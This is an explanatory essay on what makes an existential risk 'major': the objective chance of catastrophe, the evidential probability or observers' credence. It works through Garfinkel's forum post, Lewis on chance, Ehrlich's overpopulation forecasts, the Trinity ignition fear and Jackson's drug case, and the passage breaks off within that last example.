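# What makes an existential risk "major": its actual chance of catastrophe or what observers believe

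## Two ways to call a risk major

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. An existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe from a particular source, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid. Researchers rank these risks, and funders and policymakers rely on the rankings, so calling a risk "major" can affect funding and policy. Someone may call a risk major because the catastrophe is in fact likely, or because the people who have heard the arguments think it is likely. Usually both are true, but when only one is, two people can agree on every fact about a danger and still disagree about whether it was ever major.

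In May 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had to clarify this distinction for a puzzled reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people will tend to stay worried about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Garfinkel wrote that a few dangers sound bad enough on a first hearing to justify roughly 10% confidence that they lead to existential catastrophe by default, meaning if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Greater clarity about any one of them would then lower the worry in about nine cases out of ten. The reader couldn't see where that figure came from, and asked whether Garfinkel was assuming that human psychology inflates every danger to 10%, or that nine risks in ten have a probability of doom below 10% and the tenth a higher one.

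Garfinkel replied that he had in mind a rational, or at least boundedly rational, person, not a psychological flaw. But he had been using two notions of probability at once. The first is how confident it is reasonable to be that something will happen, or what betting odds someone should accept on it. The second is how likely it "actually" is. He uses the second notion to define a major risk, which requires "the objective probability of doom to be high". Someone who has only just heard of a danger can therefore be 10% confident that it is a major risk, and should expect further study to show that it isn't.

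Garfinkel's reply contains a slip. He writes that someone who assigns "a 10% credence to something not being a major risk" should be about 90% confident that further evidence will show that it isn't one. He must mean a 10% credence in its *being* a major risk, which fits the rest of the comment.

### Catastrophe, risk, major risk

Arguments about major risks often slide between three questions, and only one of them is about the word "major".

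What counts as a catastrophe is a question about outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares these definitions with a range of alternatives. She wants a definition that covers a nuclear war leaving a few survivors permanently at subsistence level, and a world dictatorship that never ends. Defining catastrophe can also involve probability. Greaves imagines a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling. A good future is still possible under it, so little potential has been lost if "potential" means the best future still open to humanity. She thinks it should still count as a catastrophe, so she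 prefers to speak of a loss of *expected* value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. She then has to specify which kind of probability to use.

A source poses an existential risk if there is any chance, even one in a billion, that it will cause an existential catastrophe.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) explains that in ordinary risk analysis, the size of a risk is the probability of the event multiplied by its severity. A flood can be a major risk because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Existential risks, however, hardly vary in severity. If every catastrophe on the list means extinction, the risks can be compared only by probability, and "major" has to mean something like "probable enough". It is still unclear how probable a risk must be to count as major, and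 in what sense of "probable".

### Credence, evidence and chance

Suppose a café owner rolls a die against customers for the price of a coffee. The die has a lead weight in it, so it lands on six half the time. A customer who doesn't know about the weight feels lucky and is 90% sure of a six. A person's *credence* is how confident they are, on a scale from 0 to 1, that something is true or will happen. This customer's credence in a six is 0.9.

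The die looks ordinary, though, and ordinary dice show a six about once in six rolls. His evidence therefore supports a credence of about 0.17, whatever his actual credence is. This is the *evidential probability*. The *objective chance*, meaning how strongly the world tends towards an outcome regardless of anyone's beliefs, is 0.5. If he sees thirty sixes in sixty rolls, the evidential probability rises towards 0.5 and the chance stays the same, but his credence may not change if he isn't paying attention.

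A risk is major on Garfinkel's *chance definition* if the objective chance of existential catastrophe from it is high. It is major on the *credence definition* if observers who know the arguments have a high credence in existential catastrophe from it, and on the *evidence definition* if the evidential probability of existential catastrophe from it is high. The evidence definition is closest to how Bostrom and Ord talk about risk.

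The credence and evidence definitions both fall on the "belief" side of Garfinkel's contrast and are easy to confuse, but they give different answers when people reason badly. Greaves remarks that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone massively more pessimistic about humanity's future. That person's credence in doom has risen, although the evidence hasn't changed. She also holds that there is a fact about what a body of evidence supports, even where people struggle to work it out. But evidence always belongs to a particular person at a particular time, so under the evidence definition a risk can be major for an insider and minor for everyone else.

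Researchers don't always distinguish objective from subjective probability. Beard and colleagues, who collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential catastrophes, chose to discuss the two interchangeably because they were studying the methods behind the estimates. By "objective" they mean based on the frequency of past events. That works tolerably for asteroid strikes, which have left a record, but not for the chance definition as a whole, because humans can only ever observe a past frequency of zero for their own extinction. The definition therefore needs a concept of chance that applies to an event that happens only once.

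### What "objective" could mean

Garfinkel explains the objective kind of probability in two ways. One is to imagine replaying history a billion times, with slight tweaks to the initial conditions, and to ask how often doom would follow. This resembles the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again, which is the subject of the essay *Replaying Life's Tape*. The other is that the objective probability is basically what someone's credence should become after they gain "dramatically more complete evidence and arguments".

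Garfinkel's two explanations agree well enough for the café die. Half the replays come up six, and a customer who had X-rayed the die and watched ten thousand rolls ought to have a credence of one half. But if he also had a high-speed film of the die leaving the owner's hand, and a computer to work out the bounces, his credence for that roll ought to go most of the way to 0 or 1. If he then saw the result, it ought to go all the way. The replays, each with a slightly different throw, would still come up six half the time. So if "more complete evidence" includes evidence of how things turned out, the two explanations give different numbers, and the difference can approach 1.

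The replay explanation also has a gap, because nobody has said how slight the tweaks are. If physics is deterministic and there are no tweaks, every replay comes out the same and every chance is 0 or 1. If the tweaks are large, the replays are no longer replays of our history. To get around determinism, Greaves looks for chances in theories of large-scale things such as coins, people and states. She calls these macrotheoretical chances.

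The philosopher David Lewis covered much of this ground in 1980 in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, and he would not have accepted either explanation quite as it stands. He objects to frequencies because there is no particular sequence of results that would come about if somebody repeated a toss forever. Countless sequences might, and in some of them the frequency is nowhere near the chance. This matters little in practice for a billion replays. If the chance is 10% and the replays are independent, the frequency would almost certainly fall within about 0.003 percentage points of 10%. Counting replays would be an excellent way to measure a chance, but on Lewis's view the frequency still wouldn't be the chance itself.

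Lewis is closer to Garfinkel's other explanation. He describes chance as credence made objective. It is what results from adding to any reasonable starting credences the complete history of the world up to a given moment and a complete account of how chances depend on history, but nothing about what happens after that moment. Garfinkel's version lacks this cut-off. With it, the film of the die is no longer a problem, because the film is evidence about a later chance.

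Chances change with time. In Lewis's example, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tosses a coin at every fork and hopes to reach the centre by noon. The chance of success might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78% at 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and the chance is 100% from then on. If "major" is defined by chance, a risk is therefore major only at a particular time. A danger may have been a major risk in one year and not in the next, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't establish what the chance was beforehand.

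The actual chance of catastrophe also depends on what we assume people will do about the danger. Garfinkel means the chance of catastrophe by default. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", where people keep working against a danger about as hard as they did when someone assessed it. These two chances could be very different for a danger that already has many people working on it. A high credence can also help lower the actual chance, because people who take a threat more seriously may do more about it.

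### From chance to credence

Lewis's Principal Principle connects chance and belief. Ismael (2008) states it plainly in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, saying that anyone who knows the chance of an event, and has no magical access to the future, should adopt that chance as their credence.

Lewis uses a coin to show how strong this is. Someone is sure that the chance of heads at noon is 50%. They then learn that the coin has an off-centre weight, that it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that copies of it land heads about 90% of the time. Suppose they stay sure that the chance is 50%, even if perhaps they shouldn't. Then their credence in heads should stay at 50% too, because all that evidence bears on the toss only through the chance, which they are already sure of. A report from a reliable witness who saw the coin land could still change their credence, because it bears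 on the outcome directly.

The principle only constrains what people who have views about the chance should think about the outcome. It does not require anyone's credence to match a chance they don't know, so chance and credence can differ. Lewis calls it absurd to think that, if a coin is fair, everybody's credence in heads is 50% whether or not they believe it is fair.

Mostly nobody knows the chance. They have some credence in each of several possible chances, and then the principle gives a weighted average:

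credence in doom = the sum, over every possible chance *x*, of (credence that the chance of doom is *x*) × *x*

In Lewis's own example, again a coin, someone has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% credence that it is 35%, and 51% credence that it is 80%. The three products are 13.5%, 7.7% and 40.8%, so the credence in heads should be their sum, 62%. Ismael calls this sum the General Recipe. Philosophers still argue over Lewis's exact wording, because it leads to a contradiction if chances are only patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future. Knowing the chance would then mean already knowing something about the future. Lewis amended the principle, but Ismael thinks he should have simplified it. The old version is a good approximation to the amended one except in extraordinary conditions, so the sum still works here.

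Two dangers can both come out at 10% in different ways. The first is a lottery with ten tickets, one of which means the end of humanity, and everybody knows it. The chance of doom is 10%, and so is the credence. The second is a sealed box that contains either nothing or a bomb that will certainly go off. The chance of doom is either 0 or 1, and people are 90% confident that it is 0. Weighting each possible chance by people's confidence in it gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, which is also 10%.

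Someone deciding today how much to spend on getting rid of the lottery or the box should, other things equal, spend the same on either. But research affects the two differently. Studying the drum more closely leaves the 10% where it is, because the remaining uncertainty comes from a chance everyone already knows. Opening the box lowers the credence in doom from 10% to zero nine times in ten, and raises it to 100% one time in ten. Garfinkel later gave an example of the same form as the box, with slot machines that have either a 0% or a 100% chance of paying out and a 90% credence that any given machine never pays out. So the answer to his reader's question is that the nine in ten holds for boxes but would not hold for a lottery.

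Which of the two risks is major depends on the threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which a risk counts as major. If the threshold is 50%, the lottery is certainly not major, and the box has a 10% probability of being major. If the threshold is 5%, the lottery is certainly major, but the box still has a 10% probability of being major, because its chance of catastrophe is either 0 or 1 and the change in threshold doesn't affect either case. The lottery's classification therefore changes without any new information about the lottery.

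Between these extremes, someone's credence in doom only loosely limits their credence that the risk is major. Their credence in doom is the average of the possible chances of doom, weighted by their credence in each. Chances above the threshold raise that average, so their credence that the risk is major must be less than their credence in doom divided by the threshold. With 10% credence in doom and a threshold of 50%, that means less than 20%. With a threshold of 5%, there is no useful upper limit, since 10 divided by 5 is more than 1. There is a lower limit of about 5%, because the chances can't average 10% if they are all 5% or less. So a person who gives doom 10% might be anywhere from about 5% to 100% confident that the risk is "major" in this weaker sense.

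Garfinkel says only "high" and sets no threshold. His reader had guessed 10%, and he neither accepted that figure nor offered another. His slot machines either always pay out or never do, so any threshold between 0 and 100% sorts them the same way. He would need a specific threshold for the more sophisticated version he mentions, which has a continuum of machines. The simplification also hides a change in what his own 10% refers to. In the post, it is the credence that a danger leads to catastrophe by default, but in the reply it is the credence that the danger is a major risk. Those credences are equal for a box but differ for a lottery.

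Another commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* used the same arithmetic to argue that Garfinkel's 10% was too high. The commenter estimated that for about 99% of the ideas that provoke an "oh, hm" on first hearing, a second look would lower the credence in doom to 1% or so. Even if the remaining 1% turned out certain to kill everyone, the starting credence could be no more than 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or roughly 2%. This calculation averages future credences rather than chances, but it works the same way because a reasonable person's credence now should equal the average of the credences they expect to end up with. Someone else replied that small changes to the assumptions would give 10% again, for instance if Garfinkel meant a shortlist of ten dangers of which one is certain. Garfinkel did have a shortlist in mind. He reserves his 10% for the handful of most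 plausible dangers, and says that others, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, deserve less than 1% from the start.

### Room to be wrong

The main reason to adopt the chance definition is that it lets people be uncertain or mistaken about whether a risk is major. Garfinkel thinks there are a few dangers that we don't yet know to be major risks, but have heard enough about to take the possibility seriously. This ordinary view is very hard to express under the credence definition, because one would find out whether a risk was major by polling the people who know the arguments. If most of them were frightened, the risk would count as major, and they could hardly be wrong about that even if they were wrong about the catastrophe.

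The evidence definition does better, since it allows people to be wrong about a risk when they misjudge what their evidence supports, but not when they reason correctly from misleading evidence. Greaves gives an example in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to see the regime fall within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that the rulers have AI technology that makes their hold on power permanent. The chance that humanity never recovers is close to 1, but nearly everyone's credence in it is low, as it should be given their evidence. Only the chance definition implies that these people are in worse trouble than they think.

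A drawback of defining "major" by actual chance is that nobody can look the chance up. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, observes that there is little agreement about what chance is. People also can't act on a chance they know nothing about. Lewis says that chances guide action only through people's beliefs about them, that is, through the sum of the possible chances weighted by those beliefs. Someone deciding what to do this year about a sealed box can use the 10%, but even if the box is empty, they can't use that fact without knowing it.

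The table below sorts dangers by chance and by credence, and includes only fairly clear cases. Both entries in the top row are versions of Greaves's dictatorship because real examples are hard to find. If a past danger had ended in extinction, nobody would have survived to list it. Garfinkel gives overpopulation as an example of a danger that worried many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s but that he judges, with hindsight, not to have been a major risk. The table omits nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI because experts still disagree over which row they belong in.

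| | High credence in catastrophe | Low credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **High chance of catastrophe** | The permanent dictatorship, once everyone has found out that it is permanent | The permanent dictatorship, while only its inner circle knows |
| **Low chance of catastrophe** | Overpopulation, to those who feared it most in the 1960s and 1970s | The collapse of honeybee populations |

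## Overpopulation, feared in the 1970s

Garfinkel thinks someone who had just heard of *The Population Bomb* could reasonably have put the chance that overpopulation was a major risk at about 10%. With hindsight, he says, it wasn't one. Whether he is right about that depends partly on what would have happened if nobody had tried to address it, which is hard to find out.

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968), a Stanford biologist who had previously studied butterflies and the plants they feed on, declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He thought at least 3.5 million people would starve in 1968 alone, and that the next nine years would "probably tell the story". In the revised edition of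 1971, he extended the period in which he expected the famines to the end of the 1980s. But he now expected at least ten million people to starve in each year of the 1970s, or 100 million over the decade.

His argument started from doubling times. For thousands of years the human population had doubled about once a millennium. Then it doubled in 200 years, then in 80, and in 1968 it was on course to double in 37. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so an extrapolation can give a date on which the population becomes infinite. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes one such forecast.

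In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, published *The Limits to Growth*, a report that used early computer models. According to Collapse Life's *Remembering the man who revived anti-humanism*, the report argued that exponential growth in population and the economy would eventually exceed the Earth's capacity. It projected that, if the trends didn't change, this would happen within a hundred years and population and industrial output would then fall steeply.

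Neither book's main forecast is an existential catastrophe. There were about 3.5 billion people in 1968, so if 500 million had starved, six in seven would have survived. That would have been the worst famine in history, but humanity could have recovered from it. Ehrlich also wrote that without a balance between births and deaths, "mankind will breed itself into oblivion", and one of his three scenarios ends in extinction. In the passage that Gizmodo's *The Population Bomb* reprints, radiation makes two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable, the last humans die out in the Southern Hemisphere, and the most intelligent survivors are cockroaches. Fifth Estate's 1969 review, *Earth Read-Out*, attributes this to a nuclear war in 1980, brought on by food shortages and population pressure. Gizmodo also quotes Ehrlich as saying that none of the scenarios would come true as stated, but that they showed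 the kinds of disaster to expect.

Even if Ehrlich had been right about the famines, Garfinkel would still have a case. For overpopulation to be a major existential risk, the famines would also have needed a high chance of causing permanent harm to humanity.

### What happened to food and people

Famines in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, killed millions of people, not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich predicted. Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), reports that the world death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73. It also compares 37% of people undernourished in 1969–71 with 8.2% in 2024. The first figure is for developing countries and the second is probably for the whole world, so the comparison overstates the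 improvement.

Ehrlich was less wrong about population growth than about food supply. If the population had kept doubling every 37 years, it would have reached about 10.4 billion by 2026. It reached 8.3 billion, still well over twice the number in 1968. Meanwhile, the calories available per person rose by more than a third, according to Reason, so the total food supply must have roughly tripled. Farmland expanded far less, and most of the extra food came from higher yields per hectare.

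Fertility also fell, but too slowly to make much difference in the 1970s. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s. IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of United Nations figures, puts the average at 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 now, and reports that more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, July 2026) still used that projection. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier.

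### Was the chance ever high?

One defence of Garfinkel's verdict is that the chance was low all along, because fertility was already set to fall and yields to rise. Ehrlich himself explained that as countries industrialised, children became less useful as farm hands and more expensive to raise, so people wanted fewer of them. In 1971 he saw no sign of this in most poorer countries, but it did happen. Brazil's population was doubling every 22 years in 1968, and its fertility then fell steeply without any compulsory national programme. The better seeds weren't a response to Ehrlich's book either. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, began working on wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and farmers in India were already planting the new varieties when the book came out.

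The rival account is that the danger was real and people dealt with it. Borlaug and his funders were trying to prevent hunger. Warnings about population also predated Ehrlich's book, which took its title from a pamphlet that the Hugh Moore Fund first issued in 1954 and distributed in more than two million copies. Later, as Collapse Life recounts, the United States and the United Nations paid for programmes to reduce fertility in poorer countries, and China limited most families to one child. Some of these efforts were brutal. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, writes that Ehrlich wanted the US to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help with coerced sterilisation in India. It is hard to say how much these efforts lowered fertility, because fertility also fell in places that never tried them.

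Garfinkel's definition uses the chance of catastrophe by default, so applying it requires deciding which of these responses were special efforts and which would have happened anyway. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* describes Ehrlich's method as projecting trends from "current, constant, unmodified behavior". If that is the default, parents never decide to have smaller families, farmers never try better seed, and catastrophe is certain. Ehrlich calculated that doubling every 37 years for 900 years would produce 60 million billion people, or about 100 for each square yard of the Earth's surface, including the sea. He called the assumption absurd, and it is. By the same standard, every bend in a road would be a major risk, because a car is certain to crash if its driver never turns the wheel.

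A more sensible default would let parents and farmers respond to their own circumstances, but leave out whatever governments and charities did specifically to avert disaster. That default includes Brazil's smaller families but not China's one-child policy. Borlaug's wheat is harder to classify. Breeders improve crops all the time, and farmers buy good seed because it is profitable, but this seed came early and spread fast because foundations and governments feared mass hunger. Under the chance definition, we can't tell whether overpopulation was a major risk without deciding whether the default includes the wheat. If it does, the chance of catastrophe looks low. If it doesn't, the world of the 1970s has to feed a fast-growing population from older varieties, and nobody knows how much famine or war would have followed.

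If people heed a justified warning and avert the danger, whoever raised it may later look exactly like someone who raised a false alarm. Dates and the wording of the warning help to tell the two apart. A response that began before a warning can't be due to it. Ehrlich's defenders can't say that the famines he predicted for the 1970s failed to arrive because people listened to him, since he had written that no crash programme could stop them. They can make that argument about "oblivion", which he predicted only if births and deaths stayed out of balance.

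When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the *New York Times* called his predictions "premature", and Blaze Media's *NYT is getting crushed online for downplaying infamous 'population bomb' false alarm* (2026) collected angry replies that they were simply wrong. "Premature" is too mild for his predictions of famine by a specific date, which were wrong. The word isn't very convincing for the longer term either, at least as far as population size goes, because the UN expects the population to grow by about another 24% before it peaks, and farmers have already coped with growth of about 137% since 1968.

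### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich's critics often cite a bet he lost. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, bet him that raw materials would get cheaper over the next ten years. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they tracked the price of $200 worth of each. Simon would pay Ehrlich any rise in the total price after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any fall. The price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

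Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, asked what would have happened if the two men had made the same bet in other years. They used the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 to simulate a new bet starting each year. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 ten-year bets (61.2%) and 49 of the 83 twenty-five-year bets (59.0%). His average return on a ten-year bet would have been 10.5%. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for him.

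Other reruns came out better for Simon. Kiel and colleagues mention one, by McClintick and Emmett in 2005, in which he wins five of the century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. In another, by Perry in 2008, he wins again from 1990 to 2000. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data went through the decades in 2024 and found that the winner kept changing, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*. These results are compatible, because a few steep falls in price can outweigh a larger number of rises. The 98 bets are also less evidence than they seem, because each shares nine of its ten years with the next, so the data contain only about ten separate decades.

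One result therefore says little about who had the better chance of winning. Suppose someone in 1980 thought it equally likely that Simon had an 80% chance of winning or a 39% chance, which is about his share of the 98 reruns. His win was roughly twice as likely if the 80% figure was right, so it should have raised their credence in that figure from 50% to about 67%, a modest change for a result that appears in most environmental economics textbooks. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells borrowed goods and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. They point out that Simon should have insisted on as many materials as possible, because letting Ehrlich pick five exposed him to bad luck with any one of them.

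Metal prices are also weak evidence about famine, and weaker still about extinction, because they move with recessions, cartels and speculation as well as scarcity. Simon himself later objected to indirect measures when he refused a new bet that Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him on various trends from 1994 to 2004. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and they wanted to bet on the state of the track. He preferred measures of how well people live, and *Truth Serum*, an essay on these later bets, reports that he would have lost on only one of those he proposed, the rate of skin cancer. But even winning repeated bets on life expectancy wouldn't settle the chance of extinction, because life expectancy can rise every year until a nuclear war.

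### Reasonable and still wrong

Under the credence definition, harvests and metal prices matter only if they change what people believe. Many people feared overpopulation in 1970. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that Ehrlich's book sold more than two million copies and went through 20 reprints by 1971, and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Book sales don't measure credence, though, and readers could expect famine without expecting extinction. Simon knew the arguments and disagreed, so the definition must also specify whose credence counts.

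Suppose that most informed people in 1970 expected overpopulation to cause an existential catastrophe. If observers' beliefs determine whether a risk is major, overpopulation was a major risk then and stopped being one when those people changed their minds. It would also have stopped being one if they had lost interest and gradually come to think a catastrophe unlikely, even with no change in food supplies or fertility rates.

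This makes it hard to say what the worriers got wrong. Blaze Media quotes Kenneth Emde, who read *The Population Bomb* as a college student, took it to heart and now has no grandchildren. He calls his younger self "gullible and stupid". But if he told his friends at the time that overpopulation was a major risk, then on the credence definition he was right, partly because of his own fear, and Garfinkel, who says it wasn't a major risk, is mistaken. A defender of the definition can reply that Emde was wrong about how likely the catastrophe was. That is true, but the chance definition was meant to answer that very question, and "major" now describes only how worried people were.

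Emde judges himself more harshly than the chance definition does, since under that definition he could have been wrong without being gullible. Someone who gave 10% credence to overpopulation being a major risk isn't refuted by finding out that it wasn't, any more than a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain is refuted by a dry day. Even someone who gave it 60% could have reasoned well from the evidence they had. A student in 1970 could see that the population was doubling faster and faster, and could read a Stanford biologist's claim that poor countries' food production was falling further behind every year. News of better wheat in India was easier to miss.

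It is harder to say the same of Ehrlich. He knew why fertility had fallen in rich countries, and he mocked optimists who were encouraged by falling birth rates, comparing them to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in late December and thinks spring is coming. He also claimed that *nothing* could prevent a rise in the death rate, which left him almost no room for error and was overconfident in 1968, whatever happened afterwards.

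The last chapter of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* is called "What if I'm Wrong?", and in it he argues that people would still be better off for having acted. Whether that is true depends on what they did. A 10% credence that overpopulation was a major risk would have justified spending a great deal on higher-yielding wheat, which was worth having anyway, but it is much harder to see how it could have justified sterilising people against their will.

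## The first atomic test and particle colliders

Whether a nuclear explosion can set fire to the atmosphere depends only on physics, whereas estimating the chance of mass famine in 1970 required guessing how parents, farmers and governments would behave. If an explosion can't ignite the atmosphere, the chance of that catastrophe at the first atomic test was zero, no matter how much anyone feared it.

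In 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them was Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Edward Teller came into the office one day and asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. Teller wondered whether that energy could heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller accepted this very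 quickly, and that Oppenheimer did too when he returned.

People were still joking that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere when the Manhattan Project first tested one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the code name Trinity. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether it would. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, saw a flash that lasted much longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

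### Why the air doesn't burn

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report dated August 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from reactions faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from electrons in the very hot air. Air is so transparent to this radiation that nearly all of it escapes. The three physicists compared the gains with the losses over a range of temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger, and in one version assumed a reaction whenever two nuclei touched.

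Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at just over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of the abstract, according to which no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. That would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, or a ball over 12 metres across, whereas the plutonium in the Trinity bomb would have fitted in one hand. In an explosion that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, an effect Compton had discovered in the 1920s.

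The physicists noted a "distant" possibility that air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They wrote this a year after the test. In July 1945 the project had only earlier calculations. That October, Teller told Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because their conclusions about the test had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so the comparison helped his case, but he had no obvious reason to invent it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. To make the oceans burn, someone would have to increase their deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, twentyfold and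 then set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the danger comes from a magazine interview. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *American Weekly* that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) gives this version, but Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

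No known calculation produces either number. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found nothing in the 1946 report that resembles a probability of catastrophe or could be used to derive one. Bethe gave two somewhat inconsistent explanations for the figure attributed to Compton. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the planet. Bethe also said in 1991 that Compton hadn't seen the calculations and went on worrying for years.

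So the three-in-a-million figure is poor evidence of how likely anyone competent thought ignition was, but better evidence of the risk Compton was willing to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, though Germany had surrendered by the day of the test.

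### Whether the test was a risk at all

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) calls the Trinity test the first man-made existential risk, although he accepts that it was physically impossible for the test to ignite the atmosphere. He argues that a risk requires only "some subjective probability of an adverse outcome", given what people knew at the time. If we can't tell whether something is objectively risky, it is risky in the subjective sense, and we have to base our decisions on that sense.

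Taken literally, "some subjective probability" is a very low bar. Bethe thought a few people might have accepted Fermi's bet, and the fear of a single guard would have been enough to make the test an existential risk. Bostrom evidently wanted something stricter, because elsewhere in the same paper he speaks of the *best* current estimate. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he later takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence an ideally reasonable observer should have given the evidence now available. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe for you if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, and it may be rational to stay out.

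That refinement excludes the guard's worry, and Compton's too if he was worried only because he hadn't read Bethe's calculations. But it leaves open which evidence was "available". Bethe's calculations were secret from nearly everyone else, so an ideally reasonable farmer in New Mexico, told only that scientists were about to try something that might ignite the air, should have been much more worried than Bethe.

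Toby Ord reaches a similar position in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that long-run frequencies are no use for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so he uses evidential probability, based on the best evidence humanity has. He says this kind of probability is familiar from courtrooms, banks and betting shops. This is a good argument against frequencies, but not against chance, since David Lewis also rejected frequencies and still believed in chances. Trinity shows that we can sometimes work out the chance of an event without any record of similar events, as Weaver and Wood did.

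By the chance definition, the test wasn't an existential risk at all. By the evidence definition it was, but Bostrom doesn't claim that it was a *major* one, and by July 1945 it probably wasn't, because people who had followed Bethe's argument had good reason to put the probability very low. The best case for calling it major comes from the interval in 1942 between Teller's question and Bethe's answer, when a well-informed physicist might reasonably have given ignition a few per cent. If the threshold is 1%, the bomb may briefly have been a major risk then.

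The credence definition implies, more oddly, that Teller created the risk by asking about it, since nobody in the group had been worried before. Bethe would then have mostly removed it with his calculations.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The strongest argument against using chance to guide action comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in a 1991 article in the journal *Ethics*. A doctor has three drugs to choose from for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

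The doctor should prescribe drug A. Suppose that a complete cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8 and the patient's death is worth minus 1,000. Drug A is then worth 8. Since she is 50% confident that B is the cure, B is worth half of 10 plus half of minus 1,000, or minus 495, and the same goes for C. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug, because B is better if the actual chance that it kills the patient is 0, and C is better if that chance is 1. A doctor who insisted on going by the actual chances could therefore never prescribe A.

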